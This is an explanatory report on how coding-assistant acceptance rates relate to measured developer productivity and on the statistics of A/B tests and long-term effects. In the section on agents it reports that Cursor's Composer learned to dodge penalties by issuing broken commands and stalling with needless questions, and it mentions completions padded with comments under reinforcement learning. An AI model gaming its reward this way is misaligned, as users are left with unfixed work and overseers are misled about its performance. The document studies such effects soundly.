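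## Code suggestion acceptance and measured developer productivity

The *acceptance rate* of a coding assistant is the share of the suggestions it shows that programmers accept, usually by pressing Tab. Like other implicit signals, it covers every user and is available within seconds. It is easier to check than most because the software programmers use to manage code also records what happens to the code afterward, including whether colleagues approve it and whether it goes into a release.

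### How the rate can rise while help falls

Suppose a programmer sees 100 suggestions in a morning and accepts 30. The assistant's developers then add a filter that hides 40 of those suggestions, including 5 she would have accepted, so she now accepts 25 of 60. Her acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 42%, but the assistant has written less of her code.

Whether she is worse off depends on how much the other 35 hidden suggestions would have distracted her. If an accepted suggestion saves her 14 seconds and a rejected one takes 1 second to read, she loses 70 seconds of savings and avoids 35 seconds of reading, so the filter slows her down. If a rejected one takes 3 seconds, she avoids 105 seconds of reading and comes out ahead, although the acceptance rate rises by the same amount in both cases.

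A company can also raise the acceptance rate by changing the size of suggestions. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) warn in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* that a tool could cut each suggestion in half and show the halves one after the other. A programmer who had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions would then accept 60 halves but still reject only 70, because the second half of a rejected suggestion would never appear. Her acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 46% for the same code.

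Several variants of the measure avoid some of these problems, but each has its own weakness.

| Measure | What it counts | What could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions as a share of those shown | Hiding doubtful suggestions or splitting long ones |
| Acceptance frequency | Accepted suggestions per hour of coding | Offering many short suggestions |
| Persistence rate | Share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after a set time, from 30 seconds to 10 minutes | Suggesting only obvious lines |
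| Fuzzy persistence rate | Share of accepted suggestions with only limited edits after that time | Suggesting only obvious lines |
| Accepted-and-retained characters | Amount of suggested code that the programmer accepts and keeps | Writing longer code than the task needs |

### What GitHub's 2022 survey found

Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at GitHub, studied which of these measures best reflected how much Copilot helped. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free preview and matched 2,047 responses to about four weeks of usage data. On average, these users saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, or 27%. Ten minutes after being accepted, an average of 241 suggestions were unchanged and 382 were at least mostly intact.

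The survey asked people how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers to measure felt productivity. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with felt productivity, at 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with it. The researchers had expected such persistence to be informative, since a programmer who accepts bad code wastes time reading and deleting it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft worth editing can help more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

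A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people's answers. It also doesn't show that raising the acceptance rate makes anyone more productive, because people who like Copilot may both accept more suggestions and give it better reviews. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends, although the model was the same. An A/B test removes this variation by comparing groups over the same days. Ziegler and colleagues recommend using the acceptance rate to compare small changes to a model, but not as the only criterion, and not when the tool presents suggestions differently.

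The survey's other limitation is that it measured only how productive people felt. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a small earlier study in which programmers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster with it.

### Training models on accepted code

GitHub first optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. By October 2025 it had concluded that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. It also began to optimize for the number of suggested characters that users accept and keep. Its new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and cut the delay before a suggestion by 35%. Because both measures rose, the higher acceptance rate probably didn't come just from shorter suggestions.

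Under the new approach, an early version trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, wrote overlong completions padded with comments. GitHub then penalized unnecessary comments. Tracking both acceptance rate, which favors short completions, and retained characters, which favors long ones, gives a company some protection against completions that are too short or too long.

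Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, uses users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions directly as a reward signal. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that handles over 400 million requests a day. Every 1.5 to 2 hours, Cursor releases an updated model to users and collects their decisions for the next round of training.

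In Jackson and colleagues' simplified version, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

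With these numbers, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. The filter in the invented example would score better under a reward like this, since hiding 5 good suggestions loses 3.75 points and hiding 35 bad ones gains 8.75. The filter would help a programmer who loses 3 seconds to each bad suggestion but hurt one who loses only 1 second. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

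The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79, getting as much code as before while rejecting about 30% fewer suggestions. This looks like a real improvement, although Jackson and colleagues do not report whether programmers finished their work sooner.

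### Whether programmers with AI finish more work

Randomized trials have measured output and time directly. The main trials compared programmers with and without an assistant, so they can show how much an assistant helps overall and whether programmers judge that help accurately, but not whether the version of an assistant with the higher acceptance rate leads to more finished work.

The largest of these studies, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), combined field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. The main outcome was the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them. A pull request is a fairly stable unit of work within one organization.

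Many developers who were offered Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on those who used it by scaling up the difference in output between developers who were offered access and those who weren't. For example, if an offer of access raises use by 40 percentage points and output by 10%, the implied effect of use is 25%. Across 4,867 developers, they found that Copilot increased completed pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

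In a Google trial reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers the same complex task. They also found that AI features reduced the time it took, by about 21%, again with a wide margin of error.

The research organization METR got the opposite result in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were concerned that AI could raise the number of pull requests without more work getting done, if programmers split their changes into smaller pieces. They had 16 experienced developers list 246 tasks in advance, from large projects the developers already knew well, and randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

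Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues thought that large, complex projects and the developers' own expertise had limited how much the AI could help. Some developers found that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, but the evidence for that was unclear.

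The difference between felt and measured speed weakens the case for acceptance rate as a measure of productivity, because GitHub's survey compared the rate with how productive developers felt. But if developers all overestimate AI's help by a similar amount, those who feel most helped may still be the ones it helps most. The survey couldn't test this because it had no independent measure of output.

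### What newer data say about speed

METR measured the slowdown with tools that are now well out of date, and its attempt to repeat the trial ran into problems. The new study began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

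METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The choice of tasks submitted to a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose AI cuts the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks by 60%, and for the other six by 5%. The average saving is 27%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI speeds up least, the measured saving will be 5%, even with perfect randomization.

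METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to do tasks the slower way, without AI. Measuring time had become harder because a developer might work on something else while an agent (a program that carries out a task on its own) wrote the code. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to err on the high side. Selection may have affected the 2025 trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

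Programmers report much larger gains. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. People may spend the time AI saves on things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a day has worked eight times as fast, but gains little if the project hardly needed a dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

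### Why the gain shrinks before release

Accepting a suggestion only adds lines of code, which must still work together. The programmer groups related edits into a *commit*, a saved and labeled set of changes. One or more commits go into a pull request, which colleagues review. After they approve enough changes, someone packages the project as a *release*, a numbered version for people to use.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI affected each stage of software development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared developers who began using an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% once they also added agents that take on whole tasks alone.

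| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to before | Human work still needed to get further |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | Making the lines work together |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | Testing edits and grouping related ones |
| Commits | 2.8 times | Finishing a whole feature or fix |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | Reviewing and merging changes, choosing what to build next |
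| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | Deciding that a version is ready |
| Releases | 1.3 times | Finding users |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines output from the stage before with new effort, such as review. If earlier output rises by a factor of *A* and the new effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

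Here *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises for each 1% increase in earlier output. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which means extra code can make up for only a little of that shortage.

With *σ* = 0.25, *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, multiplying earlier output by 2.8 raises the next stage's output by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because reviewers' capacity would still be limited. The model also implies that a small improvement to reviewing may increase releases more than a large improvement to autocomplete, because the effect of autocomplete has to pass through every later stage.

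Bottlenecks may not explain the whole decline, since the stages are measured in different units. A team that releases an update every month can put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often, and a developer can do far more work on one project without joining another. The 30% figure may therefore understate the increase in useful software.

Evidence from app stores suggests that the understatement isn't large, at least for new apps. Demirer and colleagues tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared, but their total use in the first three months didn't rise, and a growing share failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The marketplace data also leave out software that companies build for their own use.

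The study was not randomized, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy period. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that their commits rose by 23% in the long run. A bias of that size couldn't explain a 180% rise in commits, but a similar bias in releases could explain much of a 30% rise.

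These results suggest that early measures exaggerate AI's benefits more often than they get the direction of the effect wrong. Commits and releases both rose, but the percentage increase was six times as large for commits. Exaggeration can still lead a company that relies on early measures to choose the wrong assistant if one produces more code and the other produces code that is easier to review.

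### When agents write whole changes

A coding agent may edit twenty files while the programmer does something else, so there may be no individual suggestions to accept. The closest equivalent to accepting a suggestion is merging the finished pull request, and some companies now set targets for merged pull requests.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

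AI caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, using coworkers in the same months to account for company-wide changes. They attribute an increase of about 46% to AI at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at roughly 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the 95% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The immediate gain when someone started using AI was only about 12%, which may be one reason short trials find modest effects.

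In their study, He and colleagues found little sign that people were splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet a target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and very small ones became less common. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The main change was in how the company checked the code. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The target counted merged pull requests the same way whether a colleague or another AI had reviewed them.

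He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But someone has to notice a fault before undoing or fixing it, so these measures can miss a security flaw that nobody has found. They can also miss code so confusing that the next change takes twice as long.

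Human review has become less common for some AI-written code elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for how much each contributor submits, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

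Instead of acceptance, a company can also measure whether an agent's edits stay in the code. According to daily.dev's summary of a company post from March 2026, Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on user signals and releases an updated version every five hours. The training made edits 2.28% more likely to persist and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Persistence is hard to game when programmers read the code, but an unread edit will persist whether or not it is good.

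Composer also learned to avoid penalties by sometimes issuing broken commands, which left no edit for a user to reject, and by putting off difficult edits with unnecessary questions. Cursor's autocomplete model can likewise avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which is often the right choice because the programmer can keep typing. But when a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, making no edit leaves the bug unfixed.

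## Statistical power and the length of experiments

The largest Copilot trial left a wide margin of error even with thousands of developers, and a company comparing two versions of the same product usually looks for a much smaller effect. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that effects above 0.3% were rare across thousands of tests at Bing. A test's *statistical power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

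### The sample-size rule

Experimenters usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant at the 5% level. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives the number of users this requires. If each group has *n* users and the metric has a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error of the difference between the group means is *σ*√(2/*n*). The difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

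If the true effect is *δ*, the results of repeated tests would form a bell curve around *δ*, with 80% of them above a point 0.84 standard errors below *δ*. The test has 80% power when that point coincides with the threshold for significance:

*δ* − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so *δ* = 2.8 SE = 2.8*σ*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives 15.7*σ*²/*δ*², which experimenters round up:

*n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*δ*²

For a yes-or-no metric, such as whether a user returns the next day, *σ*² is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of users who return. If half of them return, *σ*² is 0.25. Detecting a change of 2 percentage points then takes 16 × 0.25/0.02², or 10,000 users per group. Detecting a change of 0.2 points takes 16 × 0.25/0.002², or a million users per group. Because the rule divides by the square of the effect, an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many users if the variance is the same. A test for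 a 0.2-point change would therefore need all two million users of the imagined chatbot.

Detecting the same relative change requires a larger sample when the event is rarer. Detecting a 2% relative rise requires 40,000 users per group if half of users take the action, but over 516,000 if only 7.19% do.

### Why the rule favors fast metrics

Suppose a friendlier chatbot raises the share of users who continue their first conversation from 50% to 52%, but lowers the share who return the following week from 50% to 49.8%. With 10,000 users per group, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the gain and about a 5% chance of detecting the loss. It will probably record a gain on the first metric and "no effect" on the second, then launch the chatbot. Among two million users, 4,000 fewer would return the following week.

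Experiments can miss harms that build slowly even if nobody at the company prefers quick results. A team that keeps a list of metrics will tend to drop those that never reach significance, because they never help it decide anything. It will also plan the length of a test around its main metric and end the test once that metric has settled, so that the users are free for another one. The test then has too few users and runs for too short a time to detect a slow-building harm.

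Experimenters who set out to measure slow outcomes can end up measuring faster ones. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated eight tests of changes to shopping and other websites, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. They still lacked the power to measure effects on purchases or revenue per user in a practical length of time, so they used clicks and additions to the shopping cart instead.

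*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) analyzed 15 Netflix tests that compared 50 new versions with their controls. About 60% of the versions significantly affected clicks, but only about 25% significantly affected plays, which matter more to the company. Relative to the noise, clicks moved about six times as much as plays. The number of users needed grows with the square of that ratio, so measuring plays as clearly as clicks would take roughly 36 times as many users, or 180 million per group instead of the usual 5 million.

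Using the fast metric can still be the better choice. Chou estimates that a team choosing versions by clicks alone would gain more plays than a team choosing by plays alone, because the second team would miss so many real improvements. But this works only because changes that raise clicks at Netflix usually raise plays too. In Chou's simulations, when the fast metric is an imperfect guide, teams that decide by it alone often launch changes that don't improve the outcome that matters, and larger tests make this error more common. Larger tests measure the fast metric more precisely, including the part of it unrelated to that outcome.

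### No detected effect and no effect

A result that isn't significant can mean that the change did nothing, or that the test was too small to detect its effect. A confidence interval helps tell these apart. In the friendlier chatbot example, suppose the test finds a 0.2-point fall in the share of users who return the following week. With 10,000 users per group, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.2. The company has no evidence of a loss, but it can't rule out losing 32,000 of its two million users.

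With a million users per group, the same estimate would have an interval from −0.34 to −0.06 points, and the loss would be statistically significant. If the estimate were zero instead, the interval would run from −0.14 to +0.14, and the company could reasonably say that any effect was tiny. A dashboard that shows only "not significant" would not distinguish this result from that of the small test.

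### When a longer test doesn't help

Running a test longer doesn't always narrow the confidence interval, even though it brings in more users. In their 2012 paper on Bing, Kohavi and colleagues reported this problem for sessions per user, the metric they valued most. The interval's width, as a percentage of the average, depends on the standard deviation divided by both the average and the square root of the number of users. Over 31 days, the gap in sessions between frequent and occasional users widened. This made the standard deviation grow faster than the average, which almost exactly canceled the benefit of the extra users.

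YouTube's tests gained a little more from extra days. Averaged over 500 experiments, the confidence interval for daily active users was only 24% narrower after 14 days than after one, according to *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024). It would have been 73% narrower if each day's data had been independent. But someone who watches YouTube on Monday will probably watch on Tuesday too, so the second day adds little information. In a simple model with the same users every day, a correlation of about 0.55 between any two days would produce the 24% figure, and even an endless test would narrow the interval by only 26%. To get much narrower intervals for such metrics, a company needs more users in the test.

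Users who join late also weaken the test, because the change has had little time to affect them. If equal numbers join on each day of a 14-day test, the average user has experienced the change for only 7.5 days by the end. This matters most for slow effects, such as the effect of a ranking change on daily use of a social network. If such an effect approaches its full size exponentially and takes a month to get halfway, even users who joined on the first day will show only 28% of it after two weeks. Detecting 28% of an effect takes about 13 times as many users as detecting all of it.

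A longer test can be worth running even if the confidence interval does not narrow, because the effect may grow. Kohavi and colleagues give this as the main reason to run a test for more than a week, although they found such delayed effects were rare at Bing.

### Novelty effects and very active users

A *novelty effect* is a response that fades as users get used to a change. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open in a new window, people clicked it repeatedly, probably because they were surprised. In a *primacy effect*, the response grows because experienced users are slower at first with an unfamiliar design. Adding voice to a chatbot could produce both effects if some people play with the feature for an afternoon and others need a week to find a use for it.

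Experimenters can check for these effects by looking only at new users, who never saw the old version, or by leaving out the first week. But most apparent trends in the first few days are noise. The estimate after one day is about 4.6 times as uncertain as the one after 21 days, so a change with no effect can look very good or very bad at first and then drift toward zero. Kohavi and colleagues show such a "trend" from a test in which both groups had the same version. The specialists at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that novelty effects are common, but disagreed about how often these effects change a decision.

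Short tests also over-represent very active users, a problem called *activity bias* or heavy-user bias. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a site with 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors. A user who visits on a share *p* of days appears in a *k*-day test with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so someone who opens a chatbot about once a month has only a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test.

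Doubling the length of a test only halves this bias. Wang and colleagues propose a correction that compares the full result with results that leave out one day at a time, and extrapolates to a longer test. In a simulation where the true effect was 0.333, the correction reduced the average error from 0.022 to about 0.002. However, it assumes that the change doesn't affect how often people visit, so companies can't rely on it for changes meant to make people come back more often.

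### The winner's curse

In the imagined test with 50,000 users per group, the standard error was about 0.31 points, so only a measured gain above 0.61 points could be significant. Suppose the true gain from the new system prompt is 0.3 points. The test then has about 16% power, and any significant gain will be at least twice the true one. On average, significant gains will be 0.77 points. Experimenters call this overestimate the *winner's curse*. It happens because, when power is low, a real effect usually passes the threshold only if random error makes it look larger.

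An experiment on rounded buttons shows how large the exaggeration can be. Marketing researchers reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of a site's buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. *Power Analysis is Essential* describes three repeat tests with about two to three million users each. The gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. In the wider set of eight replications, all the effects were much smaller than earlier tests had suggested, and one was statistically significant in the opposite direction.

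Low power also makes it more likely that a winning change has no real effect. If only 10% of proposed changes are real improvements, about 22% of significant gains are false when tests have 80% power. At 20% power, 53% are false, according to *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*.

A company can overestimate a version's benefit and still have chosen the best version. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this overestimate from *regret*, the loss from choosing a version that isn't the best. The overestimate matters when a company weighs a gain against a harm. If it credits the friendlier prompt with 0.77 points instead of 0.3, and records a slow loss as zero, both errors favor launching. These errors also grow when a company adds up its launches. *MUSE* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Lee and Shen showing that a total based only on significant results overstates the combined effect of a company's changes.

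A confidence interval gives some warning when an estimate is imprecise. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, compares two significant results that both estimate a gain of 4.5%. One has an interval from 4.1% to 4.9%, and the other from 0.1% to 9.0%. A company can plan around the first, but the second is compatible with almost no benefit.

### Reducing noise with earlier data

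Much of the noise in a test comes from differences between users that existed before it began. A method called CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data) removes part of this noise. Microsoft researchers introduced it in 2013, and Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023), in *From Augmentation to Decomposition*, report that major testing platforms have since adopted it. The method replaces each user's outcome *Y* with

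*Y*_adjusted = *Y* − *θ*(*X* − *X̄*), where *θ* = cov(*X*, *Y*)/var(*X*).

Here *X* is the user's behavior before the test, such as the number of days they used the product in the previous month, and *X̄* is its average across everyone in the test. Suppose users in the treatment group used the chatbot on an average of 0.15 more days than the control group during the test, but also on 0.2 more days the month before. If *θ* is 0.6, CUPED subtracts 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and leaves an estimated effect of 0.03 days. The change being tested can't have influenced what users did before they saw it, so the correction removes chance differences without removing any of the effect.

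If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of *ρ*, CUPED reduces the variance to (1 − *ρ*²) times its original value. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by 49%, so the company needs about half as many users. But detecting an effect ten times smaller without adding users would take a correlation of 0.995. CUPED also can't make a slow effect appear sooner.

The method does little for people who have just signed up, since they have no history. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments lack earlier data or have data unrelated to the metric. In *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues report that a common version of the method, which uses one *θ* for everyone, more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Calculating *θ* separately for each group avoids the problem.

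### Larger tests and pooled tests

Including more users increases a test's power but takes those users away from other tests. Chou finds that, under ordinary launch thresholds, a company with a fixed supply of users can expect to gain more from starting another adequately sized test than from enlarging the ones it has. This favors running many tests that can detect moderate gains over a few that can detect small harms. Unrelated features can often share users, but rival models can't, because each message normally goes to only one of them. A larger test also exposes more people to a version that may be bad for them.

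A company can instead repeat a test and pool the results. Averaging four equal tests of the same change halves the standard error, just as one test with four times the users would. In a comment on *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. Users should be randomly reassigned for the repeat, because the first test can affect their behavior after it ends. After one 47-day test at Bing, the two groups kept behaving differently for about three weeks.

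Pooling could also help detect slow harms. If a company has run ten tests of changes that made its chatbot warmer, it may find no significant effect on retention in any single test, but the average effect will have a standard error about a third as large as that of each test. The company learns how warmth generally affects retention, but not which of the ten changes caused any harm. The average is misleading if the company includes only the changes it launched.

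### Non-inferiority tests for guardrails

Many companies let a change pass a guardrail unless the metric gets significantly worse. Under this rule, a test with too little power passes nearly every change. A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that the metric has not fallen by more than a set margin. A simple way to run one is to check that the whole confidence interval lies above the margin. The table applies both rules to an estimated loss of 0.2 points in a retention rate near 50%.

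| Users per group | 95% confidence interval (points) | Rule: no significant loss | Rule: loss smaller than 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −1.6 to +1.2 | Pass | Fail |
| 100,000 | −0.64 to +0.24 | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000,000 | −0.34 to −0.06 | Fail | Pass |

Under the first rule, which blocks a change only if a guardrail metric declines significantly, a team can get a harmful change through by collecting less data. The second rule, which requires the change to pass a non-inferiority test, removes that incentive but allows a statistically significant loss if it is small enough. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains that Spotify applies both rules to its guardrails. GitHub uses similar reasoning when it delays a Copilot launch because the results are too uncertain to rule out a loss.

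Non-inferiority tests need many users. With a margin of 0.2 points, the company again needs about a million per group. Using several guardrails raises the number further, because a change has to pass all of them. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has less than an 11% chance of passing all ten. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes about twice as many users. A company can reduce the number of users it needs by choosing a wider margin, but small losses add up. Ten launches that each lowered a metric by 0.2 points would together lower it by 2 points, even if every launch stayed within its margin.

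### Short-lived models and rare harms

AI companies often replace a model before its slow effects can develop. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. If chatbots resemble social networks, the effect of GPT-5.1 on daily use would have reached only about half its eventual size by then. Pooling results from repeated tests is also difficult, because a test repeated two months later may involve a different model.

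Replacing a model quickly limits the harm if the problem is specific to that model. It helps much less if the company chooses each successor by the same short-term metrics, because the successors may share the harmful trait. Users also keep habits and beliefs they acquired from an earlier model. The effect of a whole series of launches is therefore more useful to measure than the effect of a single launch, and Sigerson and colleagues list it among the open problems in long-term testing.

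Severe harms are hard to detect for a different reason. They are too rare to move an average much. Suppose an assistant seriously worsens a mental health crisis for one user in 10,000, and a new version raises the rate by 20%. Detecting the increase would take 4 million users per group. A test with 50,000 users per group would produce, on average, five cases with the old version and six with the new one. If the company released the new version to 100 million people, it would harm 2,000 more of them than the old version would.

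OpenAI has enough users for a test that size, since 8 million people were 1% of ChatGPT's users in late 2025. But it would also have to identify which participants had been harmed, and many would never say so in a conversation.

Developers can get more power by testing on conversations chosen to provoke the failure. If a model answers 5% of such prompts badly and its successor answers 6% badly, about 7,600 answers from each are enough to detect the same 20% increase. The difference in power may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm in simulated conversations but not in live tests.

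## How short-term and long-term effects compare when both are measured

Some companies have kept tests running for months or years, long enough to compare a change's early and later effects. These comparisons are the best available evidence on the third premise, that some changes affect immediate pleasure and lasting benefit differently. Most come from search engines, social networks and streaming services. They track what users do, such as clicking or coming back, not how well off users are.

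### How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

Google earns money when people click on the ads next to its search results, so showing more ads can bring in more revenue at first. But people who keep seeing irrelevant ads may learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. Useful ads can have the opposite effect, *ads sightedness*.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't measure these habits well, because it mixes two effects. Extra ads change the number of clicks immediately, even among people seeing the new version for the first time. Users' habits then change too, which affects how often they click. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the effect of changed habits is often much smaller than the immediate effect, so a holiday season or a system update can hide it by shifting the immediate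 effect. They found it practically impossible to correct for such shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

Before the test, both groups see the same ads, which confirms that they behave alike. One group then sees the new version for several months. In the *post-period*, both groups see the same ads again, so any difference between them must come from what users learned during the test. Suppose one group sees four ads per page and the other sees six for three months, and then both see four. If the first group now clicks on 3.00% of ads and the second on 2.85%, users who saw the extra ads have learned to click 5% less often.

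A post-period gives no results until the test is over. To track users' learning during the test, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second group, drawn afresh each day from a large pool of users who almost always saw the old version. This group saw the new version for that day only. On day 60, both the long-exposed group and that day's newcomers see six ads per page, but only the long-exposed group has been seeing six for two months. The difference in their clicks measures the effect of what users learned from two months of extra ads.

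Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. People who keep the same cookies for months may be unusual, which could distort the results. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their findings, because ad quality predicted how users' habits changed, and there is no reason to expect a distortion from cookies to vary with ad quality.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along roughly exponential curves. If learning affects revenue in the same way, the total effect of a change after time *t* is

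*S* + *L*(1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)),

where *S* is the immediate effect, *L* is the eventual effect of learning, and *h* is the time that half of the learning takes. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once, learning eventually takes away 8 percentage points, and half the learning takes 30 days. A two-week test would show a gain of 2.8%. The gain would disappear after about six weeks, and the company would end up with a loss of 3%.

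The sign reverses only if the effect of learning is opposite to the immediate effect and larger. If learning took away 2 points instead of 8, the gain would shrink to 3%, and the two-week test would still have led to the right decision.

### The prediction model and the cut in mobile ads

Google couldn't run a months-long study for every change, so the researchers built a model to predict learning from measures available in short tests. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that blindness and sightedness depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant an ad was and how good a page it led to.

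The model had few examples to learn from because each was a separate study that usually lasted about three months. With so little data, a complicated model can fit the noise, so Hohnhold and colleagues chose simple models that people could understand. These models predicted the effects of many changes to the number and ranking of ads, but the team found changes to the page's visual design much harder to predict.

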